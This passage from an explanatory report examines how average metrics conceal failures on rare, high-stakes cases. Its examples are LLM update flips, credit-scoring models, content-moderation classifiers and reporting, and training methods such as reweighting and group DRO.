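| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | GSM8K | +12.7 | 132 of 559 (24%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MATH | +23.6 | 228 of 1,139 (20%) |

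The last column gives percentages of the questions that the old model got right, so they are higher than flip rates by Yan's definition. As a share of all 3,000 exam questions, the first row's rate would be 12%. Negative flips occurred even with large gains in accuracy. Llama's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by almost 24 points, yet the new version missed a fifth of the questions the old one had answered correctly.

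Some of these flips are luck, because a model will sometimes guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question and its successor probably won't. On the exam questions, the old model's low confidence predicted fairly well which correct answers would break (AUC 0.74 to 0.84). On HumanEval, a programming test, it predicted little better than chance for most updates, so the old model's uncertainty can't explain the flips there.

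Asking a model the same question several times helps separate real changes from noise. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked old and new versions of Llama and Qwen each of 2,000 exam questions ten times. For the Llama update, a quarter of the flips seen when each version answered once were within ordinary variation. Comparing single answers also missed 42% of the changes that ten answers revealed, such as a model going from always getting a question right to getting it right six times in ten.

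Each update in that study raised the average score but lowered the score in one subject. When Qwen2.5 became Qwen3, four law questions improved for every five that declined. When Llama 3 became Llama 3.1, about two physics questions improved for every three that declined. The Llama result is less certain because Cacioli gives two inconsistent totals for the questions that changed in that update, 591 and 426. Each subject made up a quarter of the test, so neither decline concerns rare cases, but a law firm that upgraded because the average rose could still have ended up with a worse model for its work.

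The models in both studies came out between 2023 and 2025 and have at most nine billion parameters, so flip rates may differ for today's largest systems. The tests show that updates break many cases, but they don't record how much harm a wrong answer would do, so we can't tell whether the broken cases include high-consequence ones.

A developer can also reduce flips without retraining by keeping the old model running and using it for some requests. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes several methods that choose between the two models' answers or combine them case by case. Sheng and Lu tried a simple version that sends the 10% of requests most likely to be negative flips back to the old model. For the Gemma update, this repaired 29% of the negative flips on the programming test and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. For an update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5,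 it repaired 27% of them on school mathematics but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because the new model had correctly answered some of the returned questions that the old model got wrong.

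## Credit models, short histories and large losses

A lender that updates its credit model can count flips only among the loans it made, because it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Even for approved loans, it may take two years to learn who defaults. Among the loans the lender can score, an average can hide poor predictions for unusual borrowers, unusual years and unusually large loans, so each needs its own test. A model that ranks people with short credit histories well can still fail in a housing crash, and a model that catches most defaults can still miss the few that cause the largest losses.

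### Borrowers with thin credit files

A credit score predicts default from records of a person's past borrowing. Lenders call a record with few loans, or only a few years of history, a thin file. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested how well a widely used US score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. To include rejected applicants, they checked whether each person fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying.

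The score's AUC was 7% lower for racial and ethnic minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for everyone else. These are tail gaps, although neither group is rare. The percentages understate the gaps, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.50. The gap for minority applicants was 0.054, about a fifth of the amount by which the score beat guessing for other applicants.

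AUC can also be lower in a group because its members have similar risks and are therefore harder to rank. Blattner and Nelson's second method, a model of lenders' approval decisions, allows the spread of risk to differ between groups. With this method, they still estimated that the random error in scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants.

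Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants to test whether the gap might arise because the training data contains too few minority applicants, or because one formula can't fit groups that behave differently. Giving the groups equal weight or fitting a separate model to each group barely changed the gap, and the contents of the credit files mattered more.

| Credit file | AUC of the score |
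|---|---|
| One or two accounts | 0.72 |
| 10 to 14 accounts | 0.85 |
| Past default of 90 days or more | 0.72 |
| No past default | 0.82 |

Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default. Differences in file length, past defaults and loan mix together explained 46–53% of the AUC gaps, so short histories are only part of the cause. Most of the rest came from people with no past default, whose first default was harder to predict if they belonged to a minority or had a low income. Adding data on payday loans didn't help. More volatile incomes may be responsible, but the evidence is only suggestive.

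Blattner and Nelson conclude that better prediction technology can't fix the problem. They estimate that equally precise scores would roughly halve the differences in approval rates, which gives an idea of the missing information's effect. Their tests support the conclusion for US credit files, but a Chinese study suggests that it may not hold everywhere. In *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared an online lender's machine-learning score with logistic regression, the traditional formula for estimating the chance of default. Every model did worse for customers who had opened their bank accounts recently, but the machine-learning score's advantage was largest for these customers.

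The score's advantage was therefore larger in the tail, and it remained larger when the regression used the same 20 variables, including records of phone use and online shopping. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the lender trained its score on more data and its staff may have used their own judgement in building it.

### Who gains from a more flexible model

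A new model can also change which borrowers look risky. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. According to Gambacorta and colleagues' summary, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted lower risk than logistic regression for about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but for only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

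None of the three labels fits these figures, because a lower predicted risk isn't necessarily a more accurate one. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of borrowers at three income levels, and its simple model can only fit a straight line to their default rates.

| Income | True default risk | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 5.5% | 6% |
| Middle | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| High | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |

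The flexible model predicts risk correctly for everyone, but its risk estimates for borrowers with low and high incomes are higher than the previous model's. Most members of a group with few middle-income borrowers would therefore lose from the change, even though the predictions for that group had improved. Showing that accuracy improved less in the tail would require comparing the two models' accuracy within each group.

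Fuster and colleagues describe this flexibility as one way that better technology can affect groups differently. Another is that a model may infer a characteristic it is not given, such as race, from a combination of other variables. Blattner and Nelson's machine-learning models predicted minority status better than their logistic regression, but the gap in accuracy between groups was similar in both.

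### Models fitted in good years

Defaults can also surge among borrowers whose files look ordinary. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a model to US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued from 1997 to 2000, then used it to predict defaults on loans issued from 2001 to 2006. The model predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew over time. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, small deposits or little documentation of their income and assets.

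Rajan and colleagues blame securitisation, the practice of selling loans to investors. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to interview borrowers and look for problems that don't appear in their files. Investors can't verify what a lender learned in an interview, so they won't pay for it, and a lender that plans to sell has little reason to interview borrowers.

Suppose half the applicants with a certain credit score have a 4% risk of default and the other half have a 20% risk. If interviews screen out the riskier half, a model trained on the approved loans will predict a 4% risk for that score. Once the lender stops interviewing, the average risk among approved borrowers with that same score rises to 12%.

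Falling house prices don't fully explain the error. The model also predicted too few defaults for loans issued from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues repeatedly refitted the model on more recent loans and added the change in house prices over the two years after each loan was issued, about half of the error remained.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020) dispute this explanation in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a working paper from the FDIC, a US bank regulator. They used millions of mortgages issued from 2004 to 2016, including loans that banks had kept. They fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict how many loans from every other year would default within two years. The table shows some of their logistic regression results for loans to buy a home. The last column is a simple comparison calculated from the default rates they report.

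| Year of the loans used to fit the model | Year predicted | Model's error | Error from assuming the earlier year's default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2007 | 84% too few defaults | 88% too few |
| 2006 | 2007 | 37% too few | 27% too few |
| 2007 | 2015 | 363% too many | 730% too many |

The model fitted to 2015 loans used each borrower's credit score, debts and deposit, but it predicted defaults for 2007 barely more accurately than the assumption that 2015's default rate would recur. The model fitted to 2006 loans was less accurate than that assumption.

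Private securitisation largely disappeared around 2008, yet the models remained unstable. Kiefer and Mayock gave some of them the actual house prices, interest rates and unemployment that followed each loan. Even so, the model fitted to 2009 loans predicted 42% too many defaults for 2015, and the one fitted to 2015 loans predicted 53% too few for 2016. Models can therefore fail in this way without private securitisation. It may still have contributed to the errors Rajan and colleagues found, since many of those concern loans issued before Kiefer and Mayock's data begins.

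Both studies found tail gaps, in which a model does worse in a bad year than in the years it was fitted to. Kiefer and Mayock also found that a random forest was usually less accurate than logistic regression in other years. That doesn't establish a tail regression, because they don't report a better average score for the forest. Their comparison may also be unfair to the forest, because they added up the logistic regression's predicted probabilities of default but counted the loans that at least 70% of the forest's trees classified as defaults. They had chosen that threshold using loans from 2004.

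### Why a test on the same years finds nothing wrong

Rajan and colleagues also fitted a model to some of the early loans with little documentation and tested it on similar loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error on these later loans, which they had not used to fit the model, was about zero. Lenders were still screening borrowers in much the same way as when they issued the loans used to fit the model, so this kind of test would not have revealed the later failure.

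Kiefer and Mayock explain the problem with a simple model of default. Suppose borrowers default mainly when they owe more than their home is worth. The lender can't know in advance who will end up in that position, so it uses the size of the deposit as a clue. For loans issued in year *s* to borrowers with characteristics *x*,

$$P_s(\text{default}\mid x)=\beta_0+\beta_1\,P_s(\text{owes more than the home is worth}\mid x).$$

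The numbers β₀ and β₁ can stay the same for decades, but the last probability changes because it depends on what happens to house prices. In the following example, β₀ is 1% and β₁ is 20%.

| | Owe more than the home is worth: calm years | Owe more: slump | Default rate: calm years | Default rate: slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small deposit | 1% | 80% | 1.2% | 17% |
| Large deposit | 0% | 10% | 1.0% | 3% |

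A small deposit adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of default in calm years and 14 points in a slump. A model fitted to loans from calm years gives an estimate of 0.2 points, and every test on other loans from those years will confirm it, however many loans the test includes.

The mortgage data contains a similar shift. In the model fitted to 2007 loans, buyers who had borrowed more than 99% of the home's value were about 18 points more likely to default than those who had borrowed less than 60%. In the model fitted to 2016 loans, the difference was 0.9 points.

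As with the weather models trained without strong storms, the credit training data lacks the cases that matter, although here the borrowers are familiar and only the economic conditions are new. Having many loans doesn't solve this. Kiefer and Mayock had more than 900,000 home-purchase loans from 2007, but all the borrowers lived through the same housing crash. Fitting the models to loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made the logistic regression more stable but had little effect on the random forest.

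AUC may not reveal the problem even if the test data include a slump. The model fitted in calm years correctly ranks borrowers with small deposits as riskier, and AUC measures only the ranking. If a model's predicted risks were all an eighth of the true ones, its AUC would match a correct model's, but the lender would set aside far too little for losses.

Comparing the predicted number of defaults with the actual number does reveal such an error. Kiefer and Mayock note that part of the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, requires lenders to make this comparison. But a model fitted in calm years will also pass this check as long as conditions stay calm.

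### Rankings that improve or hold up under stress

Some credit models have performed well when conditions worsened. In November 2017 China's central bank unexpectedly tightened its rules on shadow banking (lending outside the ordinary banking system). Many borrowers could no longer roll over their debts, and the default rate at the online lender that Gambacorta and colleagues studied had risen three percentage points by the end of December.

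Over the whole period, the lender's machine-learning score had an AUC of 0.639. Logistic regression scored 0.607 with the same variables and 0.594 with only the credit-card data a bank would normally have. Before the shock, the machine-learning score and the regression with all the variables performed about equally well. Afterwards every AUC fell, but the machine-learning score's fell less. This is another case in which the new method's gain was larger in the tail.

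One important reason to trust the result is that the researchers tested the regressions on the same loans they had fitted them to, which should have favoured the regressions. When they refitted the regressions to customers from 2015 and 2016, the machine-learning score was better even before the shock, and its lead still grew afterwards.

But all the loans in the test dated from before the shock, so the study shows only how the models ranked existing borrowers when credit became scarce. It did not test what happens when lenders change whom they approve, which is the failure Rajan and colleagues describe. The shock was also short, and the default rate returned to its earlier level within a year.

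Banks' own risk ratings can become more informative in local downturns. Howes and Weitzner (2025), in *Bank Information Production Over the Business Cycle*, used confidential US data on business loans of at least $1 million, for which large banks must report their estimated probability of default. Among new loans made between late 2014 and 2021, these estimates had a higher AUC when unemployment in the borrower's county was above its median for the period. The improvement was greater for new loans than for existing ones. It was also greater for larger loans and for loans with higher expected losses.

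Howes and Weitzner argue that banks investigate borrowers more carefully when a mistake is likely to cost more. Consistent with this, the ratings had a lower AUC where house prices were rising fast, which makes collateral more valuable and defaults less costly. The ratings include what bank staff know about a business, so the result is weaker evidence about a fully automated model.

Ranking was better in worse conditions, the reverse of a tail gap, but those conditions were not especially rare, because unemployment is by definition above its median about half the time. The loans also date from after the 2008 financial crisis, and only 1.13% of them defaulted within two years, while the banks had predicted 1.63% on average.

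These findings are compatible with Kiefer and Mayock's. The Chinese and US business-loan studies measured how well lenders ranked borrowers, while Kiefer and Mayock measured whether models predicted the right number of defaults. A lender with a good ranking can still reject its riskiest applicants in a slump, but if it expects only a sixth of the defaults that occur, it will charge too little for the loans it makes.

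### A few large loans

Sensitivity counts a missed default on a credit card the same as one on an office building loan. Suppose a bank has 64 defaults in a year, 60 on loans of $10,000 and four on loans of $2 million. The bank compares two models that produce the same false alarms.

| | Small defaults caught (of 60) | Large defaults caught (of 4) | All defaults caught | Amount missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
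| Model A | 40 | 3 | 67% | $2.2 million |
| Model B | 50 | 2 | 81% | $4.1 million |

Model B catches nine more defaults than Model A, but the defaults it misses add up to almost twice as much money. If the bank replaced A with B because B has higher sensitivity, the change would cause a tail regression on large loans.

The bank could instead weight each default by its exposure, the amount the borrower owes:

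$$\text{exposure-weighted sensitivity}=\frac{\text{amount owed on the defaults that the model caught}}{\text{amount owed on all defaults}}.$$

Model A then scores 74% and model B 52%. This scoring still assumes that the bank loses the same share of every defaulted loan, but large loans are often secured on property that the bank can sell. Model A misses ten more small defaults than model B and one fewer large one, so A is better as long as a large default costs the bank more than ten small ones. If the bank recovers nothing on small loans, ten small defaults cost it $100,000, and it would have to recover more than 95% of each large loan before B became the better choice.

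False alarms also need to be weighted by how much money they cost. Rejecting a sound $2 million loan costs the bank far more in lost interest than rejecting a sound $10,000 loan, so a model that catches large defaults by rejecting many large borrowers may not be worth using.

Weighting by exposure also makes the score much less reliable. If *eᵢ* is the amount owed on default *i*, a common estimate of how many equally sized cases would give the same precision is

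$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}.$$

For the 64 defaults in the example, this is only 4.6. Model A's whole advantage comes from a single large loan, which changes the weighted score by 23 percentage points. The bank can't tell from one year of results whether A is really better at recognising large defaults. It could combine several years of data and ask its loan officers to review each large default that one model caught and the other missed.

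In US business-loan data, Howes and Weitzner found that AUC rose with loan size and with expected loss, so banks were better at ranking the borrowers behind their larger loans. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study compared the largest quarter of loans with the smallest, and the largest quarter includes far more loans than the few that could seriously damage a bank. The average new loan in the data was $13.3 million, and the median was $3.6 million. Because sizes are so uneven, banks could rank the top quarter well overall and still misjudge the few loans that hold much of the money.

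## Content moderation: severe harms among millions of ordinary posts

A social media platform may never learn about a threat that its software missed, whereas a bank eventually learns which of its borrowers defaulted. Severe violations are so rare that a platform can miss more of them while making fewer errors overall, and its published figures may show only the improvement.

### From a score to a removal

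A moderation classifier scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule. OpenAI's moderation tool, for instance, returns 21 scores between 0 and 1 for each message, including scores for hate and harassment, according to *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026). A platform then sets a threshold for each action. It might delete posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest up. Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but lets more violations through.

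Suppose a million posts contain 100 credible threats, and the platform changes its settings to reduce false alarms.

| | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old setting | 90 | 10 | 5,000 | 99.499% | 1.8% |
| New setting | 60 | 40 | 2,000 | 99.796% | 2.9% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.990% | – |

Total errors fall from 5,010 to 2,040, so accuracy rises, and so does precision, the share of flagged posts that are real threats. But the platform misses four times as many threats, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, which is a tail regression. Accuracy is almost useless when threats are this rare, because flagging nothing would be more accurate than either setting, just as always forecasting "no tornado" was more accurate than Finley's forecasts. If the platform kept the same classifier and only raised the threshold, AUC would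 not change.

The old setting catches 30 more threats but also raises 3,000 more false alarms, so it does less harm if a missed threat is more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Whether it is depends on what happens to a flagged post. If a reviewer spends a minute on each one, 3,000 false alarms take 50 hours of work. If the software deletes the posts or closes the accounts, the false alarms do far more harm. A platform can therefore reasonably use a low threshold for sending posts to reviewers and a high one for automatic deletion.

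Public test sets overstate precision because they contain so much abuse. In the collections that *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) describes, the share of toxic, hateful or otherwise abusive material ranges from about 8% to 43%. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the old setting would have 99% precision on a test set in which 43% of posts were threats.

### The accuracy that platforms report

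The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the figures for the second half of 2025. The table shows those for five of the platforms.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | Implied share of violations in the tested content |
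|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although its systems missed nearly half of the violations. YouTube's systems missed almost all of the violations on its platform, a share so high that it may partly reflect how the company counts them.

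The last column can be calculated from the other three. If *a* is accuracy, *q* precision, *s* sensitivity and π the share of tested posts that break the rules, then

$$1-a=\pi\left[(1-s)+\frac{s(1-q)}{q}\right],$$

where the bracket adds up the misses and the false alarms per violation. For YouTube this gives a π of 1.1%, so a system that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 98.92%, the same as the figure YouTube reported. For TikTok it gives 96%, which means the company can't have tested its system on a typical sample of posts. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one test set, because accuracy could not be below about 90% with that precision and sensitivity. They may be averages over countries.

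The wording of the reporting rules may explain some of the differences. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the EU template asks for these metrics "for automatically removed content". Most of what a system removes does break the platform's rules, and this set excludes the posts the system missed. The template also does not specify how platforms should compute accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of removals not overturned on appeal, and could then raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

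The overall figures don't separate severe violations from minor ones. Platforms are supposed to report these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would help reveal weak performance in smaller languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

### Finding what the classifier missed

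Measuring sensitivity requires looking for violations among the posts that stayed up, but random checks rarely find the severe ones. In the example above, reviewers who read a random 10,000 of the remaining posts would find on average 0.1 threats under the old setting and 0.4 under the new one, so they would most likely find none in either case unless they deliberately sampled more of the suspicious posts.

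User reports offer some evidence without a sample. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, show how to turn them into an upper limit on sensitivity. If a platform correctly removed *T* posts and also removed *C* posts that it had at first left up, after users reported them, then

$$\text{sensitivity}\le\frac{T}{T+C}.$$

If a platform removes a million posts and later corrects 140,000 violations it first missed, its sensitivity is at most 87.7%, even if every removal was right. Successful appeals likewise set a minimum for wrongful removals. If the platform reverses 47,000 of the million removals because they were mistakes, at least 4.7% were wrong.

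Both limits hold no matter how few users report or appeal, but they can only reveal poor performance. A threat that nobody reports does not affect either figure. The limit on sensitivity also fails if the platform removes some violations through another system and leaves them out of *T*. The paper is purely theoretical, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test the method on any platform's data.

Appeals can't be used to estimate the error rate itself, because many people never appeal when a platform wrongly removes their posts. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives an example. Late in 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more innocent material, but doesn't show how much more.

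### Meta's higher thresholds in 2025

The closest real counterpart to the worked example is a change Meta made in early 2025. Meta estimated in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched some of them off and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Mistakes in the United States fell by half within one quarter.

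Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Prevalence is the share of viewed content that breaks a rule. Meta attributed the increase partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its work to reduce mistakes. Prevalence hardly changed in most other categories.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Meta did not say how much of the increase came from each cause, and it changed its enforcement policy as well as its thresholds, so the case doesn't compare two classifiers. Violent and graphic content is also a broader category than credible threats. SMEX, a digital-rights group, also disputes the improvement, arguing that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. If a platform halves its removals and the same share are wrong, it halves its mistakes without becoming more accurate.

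Later figures show how hard it is to judge a classifier by prevalence. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.19–0.20% in the third quarter of 2025, after an increase that Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attribute largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples. It fell to 0.15–0.16% in the next quarter, when Meta adjusted its detection technology. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to real-world events. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports a campaign group's finding that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025. It is hard to judge a classifier by this finding too, because it follows a change in the rules.

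### Comments that mention identities

Researchers have better data on false alarms for particular groups. CivilComments contains about 1.8 million comments on news articles. Raters judged about 8% of them toxic and recorded which ones mention a religion, race, gender or sexual orientation.

The classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* correctly classified only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 60.1% of those that mention Muslims, labeling the rest toxic. This is a tail gap in which the error is wrongly removing harmless comments rather than missing harmful ones. Developers can reduce such gaps by giving these comments more weight in training.

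These comments barely affect the average. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes a test sample of 20,000 comments, of which only 146 are in the category for Black people. The paper reports no results for groups with fewer than 50 comments, such as Hindus and atheists, because the estimates would be too unstable.

AUC can miss the same problem. Suppose a classifier gives the scores below, and 1% of toxic comments and 1% of harmless comments mention a certain group.

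| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention the group | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Mentions the group | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Overall AUC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch all the toxic comments also removes every harmless comment that mentions the group. AUC within the group is 1.0, so measuring AUC for the group separately would not reveal the problem either.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan et al., 2019) proposed two further measures that compare a group with everyone else, called the background.

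| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | A low value means | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The model can't tell toxic from harmless within the group | 1.0 |
| BPSN AUC | The background | The group | Harmless comments about the group look toxic | 0.0 |
| BNSP AUC | The group | The background | Toxic comments about the group look harmless | 1.0 |

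BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive". Each measure uses only one kind of pair, so the far more numerous comments from other groups can't hide the errors.

Dialect can cause the same kind of false alarm as a mention of an identity. A classifier that has learned to associate certain words with abuse will flag harmless posts in a dialect where those words are ordinary. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, cites several attempts to reduce racial bias against African American English in hate-speech classifiers. To correct this bias, a platform needs to know which posts are in the dialect, but it usually doesn't have that label.

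### Short tests of one ability at a time

Subgroup scores depend on which comments a collection happens to contain. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2020) instead uses 29 functional tests. Each is a group of short cases written to check one ability, and all the cases in a group share one correct answer. A classifier should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza", an example from *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

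The researchers chose the abilities from earlier studies and from interviews with civil society groups. Several tests contain text that looks hateful but is not, such as negated statements ("women are not inferior"), counter-speech that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it, and reclaimed slurs that members of the targeted group use about themselves. HateCheck revealed critical weaknesses in two commercial products and in models that were close to the best of the time. Those models are now outdated, but newer language models have shown similar weaknesses. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports the following average error rates on some of the tests.

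| Test | Correct answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful slurs | Hate | 5% | 39% | 18% |
| Implied insults | Hate | 5% | 42% | 29% |
| Negated hate | Not hate | 37% | Under 20% | 22% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hate | 71% | Under 20% | 48% |
| Quoted hate in counter-speech | Not hate | 94% | 77% | 85% |

Llama 3 missed very little hate speech, but it also flagged almost everyone who quoted hate speech to oppose it. Mistral raised fewer false alarms but missed far more hate speech. Their average scores could be about the same, even though a platform using Llama 3 would silence critics of abuse and one using Mistral would leave more abuse up.

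Functional tests don't show how often a failure matters in practice. A 94% error rate on counter-speech is serious if such posts are common on a platform and less so if they are rare. The test cases are also short and unambiguous, so a model that passes may still fail on real posts. The correct answers assume a particular definition of hate speech, which may differ from a platform's policy.

Newer moderation models are often reported with a single score. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) uses F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. On a combined benchmark, OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.77 and Meta's Llama Guard scored 0.74. A model that the researchers had trained on the same benchmark data scored 0.89, though its advantage may partly reflect that training. These scores pool many kinds of abuse, so readers can't tell from them whether a model recognises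 the rarest and most severe ones.

Tests in other languages are less comprehensive. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has up to 27 tests in each of ten languages, with cases written by native speakers. It omits reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, so it can't check for one of Llama 3's worst failures. Meta's moderation systems covered about 80 languages before it introduced its latest AI, and the company says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. That figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in any one language.

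### Replacing reviewers with language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its moderation. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

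Meta's main figures are averages. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement that, in the company's latest tests, its AI made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers "on average" and found 10% more violations. Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they should leave up.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose 2% of the human reviewers' mistakes were in one language, and the AI makes twice as many mistakes in that language but 15% fewer in all the others. Total mistakes would still fall by about 13%. The employees' accounts are not measurements, but Meta could settle the question by publishing the same comparison for each language.

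It could do the same for severe harms. Meta lists terrorism and child exploitation among its enforcement priorities, but the announcement gives no comparison for either. The company does publish how many reports of child sexual exploitation it sends to the US clearing house for them. That number rose from over 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to over 2.6 million in the fourth, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and its earlier report. The increase could reflect better detection, more abuse or both, and a count of what a system found doesn't measure how much it missed.

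Public evidence on moderation therefore shows more about classifiers' weaknesses than about whether new systems perform worse than old ones. The tests on CivilComments and HateCheck show where individual classifiers fail. Meta has compared new systems with old ones, but only on overall mistakes or on categories where the new system did better. None of these sources compares a new system with its predecessor on terrorism, child exploitation or credible threats, so performance in these categories could have declined without leaving any public evidence.

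### Wrongful removals and bans

False alarms can also be rare high-consequence cases. Meta reported in 2025 that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, but 0.1% of 100 billion posts would be 100 million. Its precision at the end of the first half of 2026 was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers check a sample of removed posts to estimate this figure. Each removal counts equally, so wrongly removing a candidate's election message lowers precision no more than wrongly removing a joke.

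A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period, while its mistake rate stayed about the same for the rest of the quarter.

Losing an account usually harms a user more than losing a post. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles. If the second explanation is correct, a test of moderation accuracy might not have included this error, because it came from a security system rather than a classifier that judges posts.

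It isn't clear whether such errors are becoming more common. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The group counts only cases that come to its attention, so the increase may partly reflect more people reporting them. Some of the takedowns may also have been justified.

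The harm also depends on how quickly someone corrects the mistake. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reports that another AI system often handles appeals against wrongful bans. People in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which accepts cases about suspended accounts and harmful posts left up, among others (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

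A platform can also protect its most consequential accounts separately. During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained of restrictions on his accounts, and the electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally. Wallace reports that Meta's response included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Such a rule covers so few accounts that it would hardly change Meta's average precision, but it limits how long a mistaken restriction can block a candidate's advertising just before a vote.

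## Training objectives that give rare cases more weight

Developers who know which cases are rare and high-consequence can give them more weight in training than a simple average would. On several image benchmarks, this has raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 25 points or more while lowering average accuracy by less than five. On one chest X-ray dataset, however, average accuracy fell by more than nine points.

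The drop in average accuracy when rare cases get more weight shows how far training on the average is to blame for poor results on those cases. If a model could do much better on rare cases with almost the same average, training on the average allowed the poor results but didn't require them. If the drop is large, improving the average does require giving up accuracy on rare cases.

### Four ways to train

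Ordinary training looks for the internal numbers θ that minimise the average loss. If group *g* holds a share $p_g$ of the training cases and has an average loss $L_g(\theta)$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_g p_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

Reweighting replaces the shares with weights $w_g$ that the developer chooses:

$$\min_\theta \sum_g w_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

A developer can give rare cases more weight by multiplying their loss by a factor greater than one, showing them to the program more often, or discarding common cases until the groups are equal in size. Training a weather ensemble on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a different remedy, because it changes how each forecast is scored rather than how much each case counts.

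Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, ignores the shares and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

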